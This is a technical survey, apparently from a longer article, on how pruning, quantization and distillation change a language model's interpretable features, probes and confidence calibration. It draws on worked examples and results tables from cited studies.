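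The Gemma perplexities are oddly high even before pruning, so they should be read with caution. Before pruning, Gemma 2 scored 410 and Llama scored 18 in the same study, though Borobia and colleagues suspect that Gemma's score is partly due to their short context of 256 tokens. The Llama results support the same conclusion without this complication. Magnitude pruning at 50% raised Llama's perplexity to about 146 times the original's, but half of its features still had a match.

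### Do the matched features matter more?

Ablating features that survived pruning changed the output about as much as ablating the others. Borobia and colleagues compared the 100 features with the closest matches after pruning and the 100 with the weakest. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average KL divergence was 0.695 for the well-matched features and 0.696 for the others, and the difference was no more than 1.2% in any model.

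This null result is weaker than it looks. Each ablation replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one feature, and compared the output with that of the untouched model. The reconstruction leaves out over a third of the variance, which would change the output a good deal even with no feature removed. Only 64 of the 9,216 features are active on any token, so a given feature is usually already off and zeroing it does nothing. Most of the 0.695 therefore probably comes from reconstruction error, which is the same for both groups. Comparing each ablation with the full reconstruction would remove that error from the measurement.

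Gerasimov and colleagues used a more sensitive test to compare stable features, which reappear across seeds, with unstable ones, which don't. They removed whole sets of features at once, taking four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones fire rarely. Removing the stable features still damaged GPT-2's predictions far more. The study compared features by stability across seeds rather than survival under pruning, but it shows that differences in importance between groups of features can be detected when reconstruction error doesn't hide them.

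### When the original's SAE can still be used

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so a developer who has already used one to study or monitor a model would like to keep it after pruning. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) found that an SAE trained on the original model does only slightly worse on a pruned model than an SAE trained for that pruned model. It also found that pruning the original SAE works about as well as training a new one.

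Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, try to explain when this works. Suppose pruning shifts an activation vector by δ. The vector that the SAE has to reconstruct moves by the length of δ, and the SAE's output moves by at most L times that length, where L is a limit on how sharply the SAE responds to changes in its input. The error on that vector can therefore grow by at most (1 + L)‖δ‖. Averaged over many inputs, this becomes

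√E_pruned ≤ √E_original + (1 + L)ε

where E is the SAE's mean squared error and ε² is the average of ‖δ‖². Gupte and colleagues call ε² the perturbation energy. For a single layer with input x, if pruning changes the weights by ΔW, then

ε² = Σᵢ λᵢ ‖ΔW vᵢ‖²

Here the vᵢ are the principal directions of the layer's inputs, and λᵢ is the mean square of the input along vᵢ. A weight change of a given size alters the layer's output more when it acts along a direction with a larger λᵢ.

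This helps explain why Wanda disturbs activations less. Take the three weights from the first section, 0.50, −0.23 and 0.07, with input norms of 1, 2 and 10. Magnitude pruning deletes 0.07, which adds (0.07 × 10)² = 0.49 to the squared error in the layer's output. Wanda deletes −0.23, which adds (0.23 × 2)² = 0.21. Wanda scores the weight on each input separately, so it doesn't account for errors from correlated inputs adding up or canceling. A third method, SparseGPT, accounts for these correlations and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

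Gupte and colleagues tested all three methods on four models, mostly at 50% sparsity. They measured reconstruction and also tested whether they could still intervene on the model through the SAE. In one test, a classifier learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender, and they ablated the SAE's gender features to see how much of this bias disappeared. In another, they ablated the features for one category and checked whether a probe for that category lost more accuracy than probes for the others.

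These are the average scores for the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Output kept when the SAE's reconstruction is used | Bias removal | Selective ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

Under magnitude pruning, the reconstruction score drops by less than 3%, while the interventions lose 57% and 79% of their effect. Even under Wanda, where the reconstruction score doesn't fall, the interventions lose 21% and 28%. An SAE can therefore pass a reconstruction test after it has become noticeably less effective for controlling the model.

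The theory accounts for the broad difference between methods but not for the details. Magnitude pruning had roughly twice the perturbation energy of SparseGPT or Wanda. SparseGPT had slightly less than Wanda at every depth, yet Wanda usually preserved the SAE better. The middle layers degraded most although their own perturbation energy was the lowest. Gupte and colleagues think damage carries over from earlier layers, which a formula for one layer can't include. Their layer-by-layer results also include several exceptions to their claim that magnitude pruning was worst on every measure in every layer. In layer 22, for example, it scored 0.442 on bias removal, compared with 0.385 for Wanda and 0.404 for the original.

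The bound also doesn't strictly apply to the Gemma Scope SAEs used in the main experiments. These SAEs output zero for a feature until its activation passes a threshold, and then the output jumps, so no finite L covers every input.

The weighting by λ is the more serious limit for an error signal. If the signal lies in a direction that varies little, deleting every weight that reads it adds almost nothing to ε², so a pruning method can keep ε² low and still delete those weights. The pruned Gemma 2 2B was also a poor language model, with a perplexity of 212 under Wanda and 141 under SparseGPT. Keeping more weights in the early layers and fewer in the later ones lowered these to 148 and 98.

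### More modular weights, but no smaller circuits

The pruned models discussed so far were not trained further after pruning. Zhang pruned vision transformers, which classify images, and then trained them further. As a control, he gave an unpruned copy the same training. He wanted to find out whether a model with fewer weights is simpler inside, as people often assume.

The weights did become more clustered. Zhang treated each MLP's neurons as a network, split them into clusters, and measured how much less connected the clusters were to each other than in a randomly shuffled copy. This gap was 0.27 in the original and the control, 0.54 after Wanda had removed 70% of the weights, and 1.03 at 90%. Most of the increase came from the positions of the zeros. When Zhang made the copy by shuffling only the surviving weights and leaving the zeros in place, the 70% model's gap was 0.33.

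The circuits, however, were slightly larger in the pruned models. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of components that could reproduce the model's decision about that class, with every other component held at its average. This took 15.0% of the components in the original and 15.6 to 15.9% in the pruned models. Training the control without pruning accounts for some of that increase, but pruning still added about 0.6 percentage points at 70% sparsity. Pruning also didn't separate the circuits for different classes, which overlapped at least as much as before.

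Counting weights instead of components can give the opposite answer. The pruned circuits have about a third as many weights as the original circuits at 70% sparsity, and about a ninth as many at 90%. But pruning removed weights throughout the model, and the circuits hold about the same share of the remaining weights, 24 to 25% compared with 23% in the original.

The control matters most for measurements of individual neurons. Zhang scored how well each class's most important neurons distinguish it from other classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.853 in the original, 0.791 in the model pruned to 70%, and 0.773 in the control. This means that the extra training made the neurons less selective, and pruning slightly offset that effect. The same training raised the control's average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89 while its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%. Without the control,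 both the lower selectivity and the overconfidence could easily be mistaken for effects of pruning.

Pruning also caused damage, and the original model's circuits help predict where. Removing 70% of the weights without retraining cut accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring only the weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. In models pruned to 90% and then retrained, classes with larger circuits in the original tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.4. Nobody has tested whether the same holds for other abilities, but if it does, pruning would tend to do more damage to an error signal that draws on much of the network than to one that needs only a few components.

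### Models trained to be sparse

Circuits seem to become simpler when a model has few nonzero weights from early on. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

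They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At equal overall loss, the sparse models' circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those of ordinary models. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, a second distinguishes single from double, and an attention head uses the first to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Performance on these tasks stayed intact when they ablated everything outside the circuits, but dropped severely when they ablated the circuits themselves.

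The 16-fold figure isn't directly comparable with Zhang's result, because it counts connections, and his pruned models also had fewer of those. Still, his circuits contain about 11,000 components each, and no one could read them the way Gao and colleagues read theirs. The tasks also differ, since recognising an alligator is much harder than matching a quotation mark.

Zhang suggests that a model trained with few connections can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning deletes weights from a model whose computation is already organised in some other way. Training his vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch would test this, but it would take a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, in both training and use. Sparse training of this kind therefore makes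 models easier to understand but gives up the efficiency that pruning is meant to provide.

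## Comparing a quantized model with the original

Duan applied his frozen-SAE test to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B after rounding their attention and MLP weights to 4 to 8 bits. He used round-to-nearest with a separate scale for each output of a matrix, and counted a feature as surviving if its correlation with the original stayed above 0.9.

| Bits | Pythia features surviving | Change in Pythia's perplexity | Gemma features surviving | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
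|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | +1% | 99% | +3% |
| 7 | 86% | +2% | 81% | −6% |
| 6 | 62% | +15% | 51% | +4% |
| 5 | 38% | +71% | 28% | +18% |
| 4 | 15% | +371% | 12% | +46% |

Most of the features that fail are degraded but still partly preserved. At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's features fall below 0.9, but none falls below 0.5. At 4 bits, 55% fall below 0.5.

### Why weak features fail first

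Each bit removed roughly doubles the spacing of the grid, and so doubles the rounding error. Suppose this error reaches a feature as independent noise with standard deviation *n*, and the feature's own activations have standard deviation *s*. The correlation between the original and quantized activations is then

r = s / √(s² + n²)

With *n* = 0.6, a strong feature (*s* = 4) has a correlation of 0.99 and a weak one (*s* = 1) has 0.86. As the noise doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, then to 1.2 and 2.4, the weak feature's correlation falls from 0.96 to 0.86, 0.64 and 0.38. The feature degrades gradually rather than breaking at a particular bit-width.

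Duan's measurements are consistent with this. He sorted features into four groups by their highest activation in the original model. At 6 bits, 5% of the weakest group and 92% of the strongest survived in Gemma, compared with 13% and 96% in Pythia. In Gemma, a simple classifier given four statistics about each feature in the original model ranked a surviving feature above a failing one 97% of the time. A developer could therefore estimate which features are at risk before quantizing the model.

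Features that fire often also failed more than rare ones, as they did in the pruning study by Borobia and colleagues. A shared seed could explain the pattern in that study but not in Duan's, because he used the same SAE throughout. Duan left out any feature that fires on fewer than one token in a thousand, which excludes over half of Gemma's dictionary and over four-fifths of Pythia's. A warning signal that rare would not have been in his sample.

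Quantization and pruning damage mostly the same features. Duan pruned each model by magnitude until its perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit version, which meant removing 16 to 18% of the weights. He then divided the number of features that failed under both methods by the number that failed under either. This ratio, the Jaccard overlap, was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma. Gemma's ratio could not have been higher, because 61% of its features failed under pruning and only 49% under quantization. Nearly every Gemma feature that failed under quantization therefore also failed under pruning.

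Part of this shared weakness may come from the SAE. A Gemma feature that barely passes its threshold can switch off after a tiny change in the activations, which would sharply lower its correlation even though the activations still held nearly the same information. A linear probe has no threshold, so it might still detect that information.

### How far Duan's figures apply

The most striking result is that the 7-bit Gemma model predicts text better than the original after 19% of its features have degraded, but this is also one of the less secure results. The unquantized Gemma had a perplexity of 459, or 46 with a longer context. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured 8.73 for the same model, also on text from WikiText-2. They start each window with the marker that normally opens a text, and leaving it out may explain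 the gap. The improvement was 6 to 7% in each of five samples, but a model that already predicts badly can improve by accident when something disturbs it. The Pythia result is less dramatic but easier to trust. At 7 bits, Pythia's perplexity rose by 2% while 14% of its features degraded.

How many features survive also depends heavily on the layer. The table above shows Duan's results for layer 4 of Pythia, where 38% of features survived at 5 bits. At layer 2, 95% survived at 5 bits and 99.95% at 6 bits. Errors from earlier layers accumulate, which probably explains much of the difference, though the two layers also have different SAEs.

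Plain rounding with one scale per output is cruder than the methods in common use, and at 4 bits it raised Gemma's perplexity by 46%. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the same model's weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, after a rotation that spreads out extreme values, perplexity rose by only 2%. The 12% survival rate is therefore weak evidence about a good 4-bit model. Running Duan's test on a GPTQ or AWQ model would be straightforward, since the SAE is public and needs no retraining.

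### Rounding the activations too

Some systems also round the activations so that the hardware can multiply in low precision. Activations are harder to round than weights because a few of their values are extremely large. For example, on a 4-bit grid from −7 to 7, the largest value in the vector (7, 0.4, 0.4, −0.4) sets the step size to 1, so the vector rounds to (7, 0, 0, 0). Sathyanarayanan and Xu call the range of values that round to zero the deadzone.

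The usual remedy is to rotate the vector before rounding it and rotate it back afterwards. One suitable rotation turns the example into (3.7, 3.7, 3.7, 2.9). The step is now about 0.53, and rounding changes only the last value, to 2.64. Rotating back gives (6.87, 0.53, 0.53, −0.53), so the small values are slightly wrong but still there.

Rotation makes a large difference in real models. Without it, 4-bit quantization rounded 93 to 98% of the values entering the second matrix of each MLP to zero. These values accounted for 19 to 31% of the vector's energy (the sum of its squared entries). After a full rotation, the values rounded to zero accounted for only 0.5%.

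Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether the form of the rounding error matters as well as its size. They rounded the residual stream at one layer to 3 bits and compared this with adding random noise of the same size. The task was copying, where the model repeats the token that followed the current one earlier in the text. The model kept 0.1% of its original accuracy after rounding and 68% with the noise. It kept 70% when each rounding error had its exact size but a random sign. The damage therefore came from many values shrinking to zero together, which doesn't happen with random errors. When the residual stream was rotated before rounding, the model kept 98% of its accuracy.

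CKA missed much of this damage. In 51% of 1,080 comparisons between rounding and noise, whichever did more harm had the higher CKA score. In the worst case, rounding multiplied perplexity by more than seven million while CKA stayed at 0.92.

### Restoring the damaged features

Sathyanarayanan and Xu used SAEs to locate the directions that carry the damage. If ĥ is the quantized activation vector, *S* is a set of features, and *d* is a feature's direction, they replaced ĥ with

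h′ = ĥ + Σ_{j∈S} (z_j − ẑ_j) d_j

where z_j is the feature's activation in the original and ẑ_j its activation after rounding. The formula changes only the chosen features. With no features chosen, the vector stays exactly as it was, so the SAE's reconstruction error can't distort the result as it probably did in the ablations by Borobia and colleagues.

Restoring the most damaged features reversed most of the increase in perplexity, and did so more than restoring random features or the least damaged ones. Setting the most damaged features to zero made the model worse than leaving them alone, so they still carried something useful. Restoring features requires the original model's activations for every token, so it isn't a practical repair for a deployed model. The experiment also measured only perplexity, so it doesn't show that the same features matter for other abilities.

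The most damaged features here were largely the most active ones. This seems to contradict Duan, but Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured the absolute size of the damage, whereas a correlation depends on its size relative to the feature. If a feature of strength 10 shifts by 1 and a feature of strength 1 shifts by 0.5, the first shift is larger, but it is only 10% of the feature's strength, compared with 50% for the second. Restoring the first feature will improve perplexity more, but a monitor that relies on the second is at greater risk of error.

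### What good 4-bit activations still lose

Sathyanarayanan and Xu also tested rotated models with every layer's inputs at 4 bits, tuned to give the lowest perplexity. With the best rotation for each of four models, perplexity rose by 6 to 16% and accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by 10 to 23%. Each model got 139 to 164 questions wrong that it used to get right, and got only 44 to 58 right that it used to get wrong. Gains and losses cancelled on the multiple-choice tests of Dutta and colleagues but not here, because a changed answer is rarely right when the model has to write it itself.

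The lost facts were mostly obscure ones. After rounding, a model got wrong 43 to 51% of the questions that only it, among the four models, had answered correctly. It got wrong 6 to 9% of the questions that all four had answered correctly, or 19% in the case of the smallest model. Once Sathyanarayanan and Xu accounted for how many other models had answered a question correctly, the original model's high-confidence answers were about as likely to be lost as its low-confidence ones.

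Details of the implementation can matter as much as the number of bits. QuaRot, a popular rotation method, can't rotate one layer input of Qwen3-4B whole because of its width. The simplest workaround is to rotate it in 19 separate blocks, which spreads an extreme value only within its own block. Using a different rotation that covers the whole input roughly halved the drop in score on one set of knowledge questions, from 11.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Ten of 42 popular open models have at least one input with this problem, though it was much milder in the others that Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured.

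### Degraded signals and collapsed computation

A model quantized to 4 bits may lose some obscure facts but is still recognisably the same model. At 2 bits, common methods usually produce a model that can't answer anything. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that these are different kinds of failure. They quantized the weights of four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with GPTQ and tested them on facts with fixed-form prompts such as "The capital of France is". At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 27% of the facts it had completed correctly before quantization, and the other three failed on about 12%. At 2 bits, all four models failed on all of them.

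They then looked inside, mostly on questions that the original model got right and the 4-bit model got wrong:

| Test | 4-bit model | 2-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the right answer among all tokens | Usually still near the top | In the thousands |
| Right answer readable from intermediate layers | Yes, in the middle and late layers, but weaker than in the original | No |
| Attention | Slightly less focused | Unfocused in every layer |
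| MLP neurons whose on/off gate has flipped | Few | Over 30% |
| Cosine similarity of MLP outputs to the original's | About 0.8 | Near 0 |
| Patching in the original's activations at the subject ("France") | Restores much of the answer's probability | Has almost no effect |

The last test is the most informative because it is causal. The later layers of the 4-bit model can still use a clean signal, so the fault lies in the signal they normally receive. Zhou and colleagues call this failure signal degradation. They call the failure in the 2-bit model computation collapse, because the later layers can't use even a clean signal and so are faulty themselves.

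They also claim that the 4-bit error resembles random noise, which is too strong. They measured how much the error's 50 main directions overlap with those of the original activations, where 1 is complete overlap. The score was about 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.8 at 2 bits, while two random sets of 50 directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would score about 0.01. The 4-bit error is therefore much less aligned with the original activations than the 2-bit error, but still far from independent of them.

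The two failures also respond differently to repair. For Llama and Mistral, Zhou and colleagues kept the first two layers at 8 bits. For Qwen and Gemma, whose errors build up evenly across layers, they protected the weights with unusually extreme values. These repairs recovered 34–68% of the facts lost at 4 bits, without raising the average above 4.25 bits per weight. Amplifying the prediction from whichever layer was most confident raised the recovery to 64–81%.

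These recovery rates start from zero because the test contains only questions that the 4-bit model got wrong. A different 4-bit model of the same quality would be a useful control, because it would also get some of these questions right while failing on others. The repair could also make the model fail questions it previously got right, so these rates overstate its net benefit.

At 2 bits, neither the same protection nor a more advanced method of compensating for the error worked. Rounding the first layer of Llama to 2 bits, with the other 31 left at 16 bits, cut accuracy from 100% to 65% on facts the model still got right after 4-bit rounding. Rounding the first six layers cut it to 2.5%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a collapsed model needs retraining.

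The number of bits doesn't determine which failure occurs. In tests by Sathyanarayanan and Xu, with 4-bit activations and no rotation, Llama 3.2 3B had a perplexity of 142 and Qwen3 1.7B had a perplexity of 35,162. Rotation reduced these to 8.4 and 11.2 at the same number of bits. The unrotated models seem to have collapsed, but only a patching test could confirm that their later layers had stopped working.

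### Why a 4-bit model can look almost unchanged

By many measures, a well-made 4-bit model is very close to its original. Zhou and colleagues found that CKA still matched each layer with its counterpart, and that answers depended on the same layers and positions. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded only the weights with GPTQ, copying accuracy in four models fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy at looking up one of 16 pairs earlier in the text changed more. It fell by 2 to 5 points in three models and, for no known reason, rose by 5 in the fourth.

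This can hold even if many individual features fail. Suppose rounding adds noise with 2.5% of an activation vector's energy, about what Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured for rotated 4-bit activations, spread evenly across all directions. The whole vector keeps a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original. A direction with a tenth of the average energy has a correlation of 0.89 with its original, just below Duan's cutoff, and one with a hundredth has 0.53. So CKA and similar measures can show almost no change in a model whose weakest features are badly degraded by noise. An error signal could be among the preserved features or the degraded ones, depending on how strong it is in the activations.

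### Reusing probes and steering on a quantized model

Developers who build a monitor or steering method on the original model want to know whether it will still work after quantization. An experiment by Sathyanarayanan and Xu suggests that an intervention can still work. They chose 30 attention heads in Qwen3-4B by how strongly the heads attended to the right answer in the original model, then doubled those heads' outputs in both the original and a version with 4-bit activations. Accuracy at looking up pairs rose from 52% to 61% in the original and from 42% to 54% in the quantized version. The experiment tested whole heads, so a steering vector along one weak direction could behave differently.

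A probe may survive quantization better than individual SAE features if its signal is spread over many directions, because it can average out their noise. In the calculation above, a single direction with a hundredth of the average energy had a correlation of only 0.53. If 100 such directions carry the same signal and their noise is independent, a probe that averages them has a correlation of 0.99.

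Quantization can also make a monitor with a fixed threshold miss cases. Rounding activations to 4 bits without rotation lowered SAE feature values by about 2% overall, because small values fall to zero. After a 2% drop, a monitor that flags anything above 10 would miss a case that used to score 10.1. Correlation doesn't measure changes of scale, so the threshold needs to be checked on the quantized model even when the feature has survived.

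Rounding can also undo recent training. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantization unintentionally restored knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. This could happen when training changes a weight too little to alter its rounded value. On the 4-bit grid from the first section, with a step of 0.071, a weight of −0.23 is stored as −3. If further training moves it to −0.21, it is still stored as −3. Anything a late stage of training added through small weight changes could be lost in the same way, including a model's habit of expressing doubt. The quantized model would then be closer to an earlier version of the network than to the one the developer meant to compress.

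## Testing whether confidence still matches accuracy

A compressed model can give the same answer as the original with much higher or lower confidence. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an original model that assigns two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and a quantized copy that assigns them 0.95 and 0.05. A system that refers doubtful cases to a person would refer the original's answer but not the copy's. Whether the copy's higher confidence is an improvement depends on how often such answers are right.

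### Two measures of calibration

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. One sorts N answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compares each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

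The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The first bin scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 and the second scores 0.24, for an overall score of 0.245.

A low ECE doesn't mean that the confidence can be used to pick out wrong answers. If the same model gave all 200 answers a confidence of 0.65, its ECE would be 0, because 130 of them are right. The Brier score rewards a model for giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones, but it also depends on accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.21 if it is right 70% of the time. A Brier score that gets worse after compression may therefore only show that the model makes more mistakes.

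Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the number and type of bins can change which of two models looks better calibrated, and that expected calibration error (ECE) is biased upwards when bins contain few answers. A fair comparison uses the same bins and the same number of questions for both models.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

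On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence can be the probability it gives to the option it chose. Free-form answers need another method. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*. In the first, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In the second, they showed the model its answer alongside alternatives and asked it to state its confidence.

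A model learns to write a stated confidence the same way it learns to write any other text. Training could teach a model to write "Confidence: 0.95" after every answer while its token probabilities still varied from question to question. Testing stated confidence is therefore a poor way to assess the confidence in token probabilities, and vice versa.

Neither kind directly measures an internal error signal. A model could be well calibrated by giving lower confidence on hard topics, without tracking anything about its own computation.

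### What rounding does to confidence

In an early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) used GPTQ to round models from four families to 4 bits and tested them on six commonsense benchmarks. Calibration error generally rose. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a text, LLaMA-7B's error rose about 4 points from 37.8. The average probability assigned to the right answer fell by 0.6 to 3.1 points in four models of about 7 billion parameters.

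This fall is mostly a loss of accuracy, although Proskurina and colleagues describe it as a loss of confidence in the true answer. The models gave a probability of 96 to 97% to whichever answer they chose, both before and after rounding. When confidence is that high, the average probability a model gives the right answer is nearly the same as its accuracy. For the unrounded Mistral model, the two figures were 61.1% and 61.3%.

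They also found that confidence shifted most on questions where the original model was already unsure. The softmax function alone would produce this pattern. If rounding lowers one option's logit by 0.5 relative to its only rival, a confidence of 0.99 falls to 0.98, but a confidence of 0.60 falls to 0.48 and the answer changes. So neither a bigger shift in confidence nor a changed answer shows that rounding did more damage inside the network.

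Zhong and colleagues tested 4-bit versions of three newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and report that calibration error rose in 41 of 48 measurements. Of those increases, 25 were less than 5% of the original model's error. All 12 of Mistral's increases were below 3%, while Llama 3.1's reached 48%. The measures were the Brier score and the mean absolute difference between confidence and outcome. Both get worse when a calibrated model becomes less accurate, so the count of 41 overstates how often the match between confidence and accuracy got worse.

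Yang and colleagues measured ECE on a larger set of eight models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and nine benchmarks. Four standard methods of rounding to 4 bits lowered accuracy in 76 to 85% of the 72 model-benchmark pairs, but raised ECE in only 58 to 67%. If rounding moved ECE up or down at random, ECE would rise in half of the pairs. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) is consistent with these results. It found that average confidence was mostly stable, with drops of 10 to 13% in a few 4-bit cases.

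ECE can move either way because it depends on whether confidence falls along with accuracy. These are averages from Yang and colleagues over six of the benchmarks, and the last column follows approximately from the others:

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.3% | 84.2% | 70.7% | 8 points |
| NF4, a common 4-bit format | 69.5% | 83.5% | 71.0% | 10 points |
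| GPTQ, guided by sample questions | 68.8% | 80.6% | 68.2% | 8 points |

Both 4-bit versions lost about 3 points of accuracy. The GPTQ model also became less confident, so its overconfidence stayed about the same, but the NF4 model's confidence hardly fell, so it became more overconfident.

In very small models the effect can be much larger. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) applied plain rounding to a model of 0.6 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the model's average confidence was still 68%, but its accuracy fell from 49% to 35%, and ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.33. At 6 bits, ECE was no worse than at 16. In a model of 1.7 billion parameters, ECE rose from 0.24 to 0.28 at 4 bits.

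### How much recalibration repairs

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number τ, chosen using questions with known answers. *SupportCal* (2026) notes that this never changes which option ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. If each question in the worked example above had two options, τ = 2.6 would lower the confidence of the 0.9 answers to 0.7, which matches their accuracy. It would also lower the confidence of the 0.6 answers to 0.54, which is too low. ECE would fall from 0.10 to about 0.03.

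Yang and colleagues fitted the best temperature for each 4-bit model on each of the other three benchmarks. Before this correction, the 4-bit models' average ECE was within about 0.01 of the originals', and afterwards it was about 0.09 to 0.10 lower. The second comparison unfairly favours the 4-bit models, because the originals were apparently not corrected, and fitting a temperature would have helped them too. Still, the result suggests that anyone with some labelled questions can easily remove average miscalibration after 4-bit rounding.

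But recalibration doesn't restore the original model's behaviour. On the six benchmarks in the table, the quantized models agreed with their originals on 82% of answers, and changing the temperature can't alter that figure. One temperature method also moved the option probabilities further from the original's, raising the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) from 0.032 to 0.045. Recalibration fits confidence to accuracy rather than to the original model, so a test of what compression kept should compare the compressed model with the original before any recalibration.

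Temperature scaling also can't restore a lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because a single temperature adjusts only the overall level of confidence. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) distinguishes this ability, called metacognitive sensitivity, from the overall level of confidence.

Other repairs take more work. Zhong and colleagues added a few vectors to the quantized model's input and trained only those vectors, using questions from the same two datasets they used for testing. Calibration measures improved in 38 of 48 cases. Most of the exceptions were in Qwen 2.5, where one measure of the "yes" probability got 40 to 53% worse in all four tests.

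Averaging over different orders of the options needs no training. If a model gives 0.7 to whichever of four options comes first and 0.1 to each of the others, its average over four rotations is 0.25 for every option, and the false confidence disappears. In *Bits or permutations?*, averaging over four orders cut the ECE of the 4-bit 0.6-billion-parameter model from 0.33 to 0.09 and raised its accuracy from 35% to 48%. This requires running the model four times per question.

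Developers can also try to preserve confidence while they quantize. GPTQ adjusts its rounding to fit a sample of text, and Yang and colleagues drew three-quarters of that sample from questions on which the original model's top two options were nearly tied. On a test of whether a passage contains the answer to a question, the quantized models made the same decision as their originals 85% of the time, compared with 74% when the sample was encyclopedia text. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, however, plain NF4 stayed closer to the original than GPTQ did with this sample.

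A system that declines to answer below some confidence should have its threshold reset after quantization. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) did this for three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The error risk always stayed below the 10% target, but the share of questions the models answered varied more with the number of bits. Quantization can therefore lead a model to refuse more questions even when its error rate stays within the target.

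### Pruning and the effect of retraining

A pruned model, like a quantized one, can stay as confident as before while its accuracy falls. Retraining may also cause overconfidence. Zhang's unpruned vision transformer went from about 6 points underconfident to about 7 points overconfident through extra training alone, so a calibration test of a retrained pruned model needs an unpruned control given the same extra training.

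An average can also hide where a pruned model is overconfident. Hooker and colleagues found that pruning reduced accuracy far more on some image classes than on others. Suppose accuracy falls by 30 points on classes that make up a tenth of the images, while the model's confidence stays the same. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy would then shift by only 3 points, although it would shift by 30 on those classes. Computing the gap for each class would reveal this. Because the gap varies a lot by chance in small classes, a second unpruned model, trained from another seed, is needed to show how much variation to expect without pruning.

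### What a student can learn from soft targets

Soft targets encourage calibration more than ordinary labels do. If a teacher assigns an answer a probability of 0.7, the student's loss is lowest when it also assigns 0.7. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the student's probability for the right answer approaches 1, so a network that can memorise its training examples ends up almost certain about all of them. Stanton and colleagues found support for this in image classifiers. When the teacher was a group of networks, the student that matched it most closely was always the best calibrated.

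Whether a weaker student copies a stronger teacher's certainty depends on what it is trained to match. Suppose three questions look the same to the student, but the teacher can tell them apart and gives option A a probability of 0.9 on two of them and 0.1 on the third. Forward KL is lowest when the student gives A the average, 0.63. If the teacher is calibrated, A is right 63% of the time on such questions, so the student is less accurate than its teacher but just as well calibrated. Reverse KL is lowest at 0.68, which is slightly overconfident.

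Stated confidence is different because a student can copy it more easily than the knowledge behind it. The teacher is 90% sure of its answer on all three questions, so it writes "Confidence: 0.9" after each. A student trained on that text learns to write 0.9 every time, but if it answers A, it will be right only 63% of the time.

The forward KL result also depends on training reaching the lowest possible loss and on new questions resembling the training ones. Stanton and colleagues found that students often finish training well above the lowest loss, so calibration needs measuring even when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities.

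### A teacher that has seen the solution

Zhang and colleagues studied an extreme case of unequal knowledge between teacher and student. In their on-policy distillation setup, both are the same model, but the teacher also sees something helpful, such as a worked solution, while the student sees only the question. The student ends its answer with a stated confidence and learns to match the teacher on both the reasoning and that confidence.

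Suppose the student model solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time. If it is calibrated, it should report a confidence of 0.4. But it has to imitate the same model given the solution, which would be right perhaps 95% of the time and report a confidence near 1.

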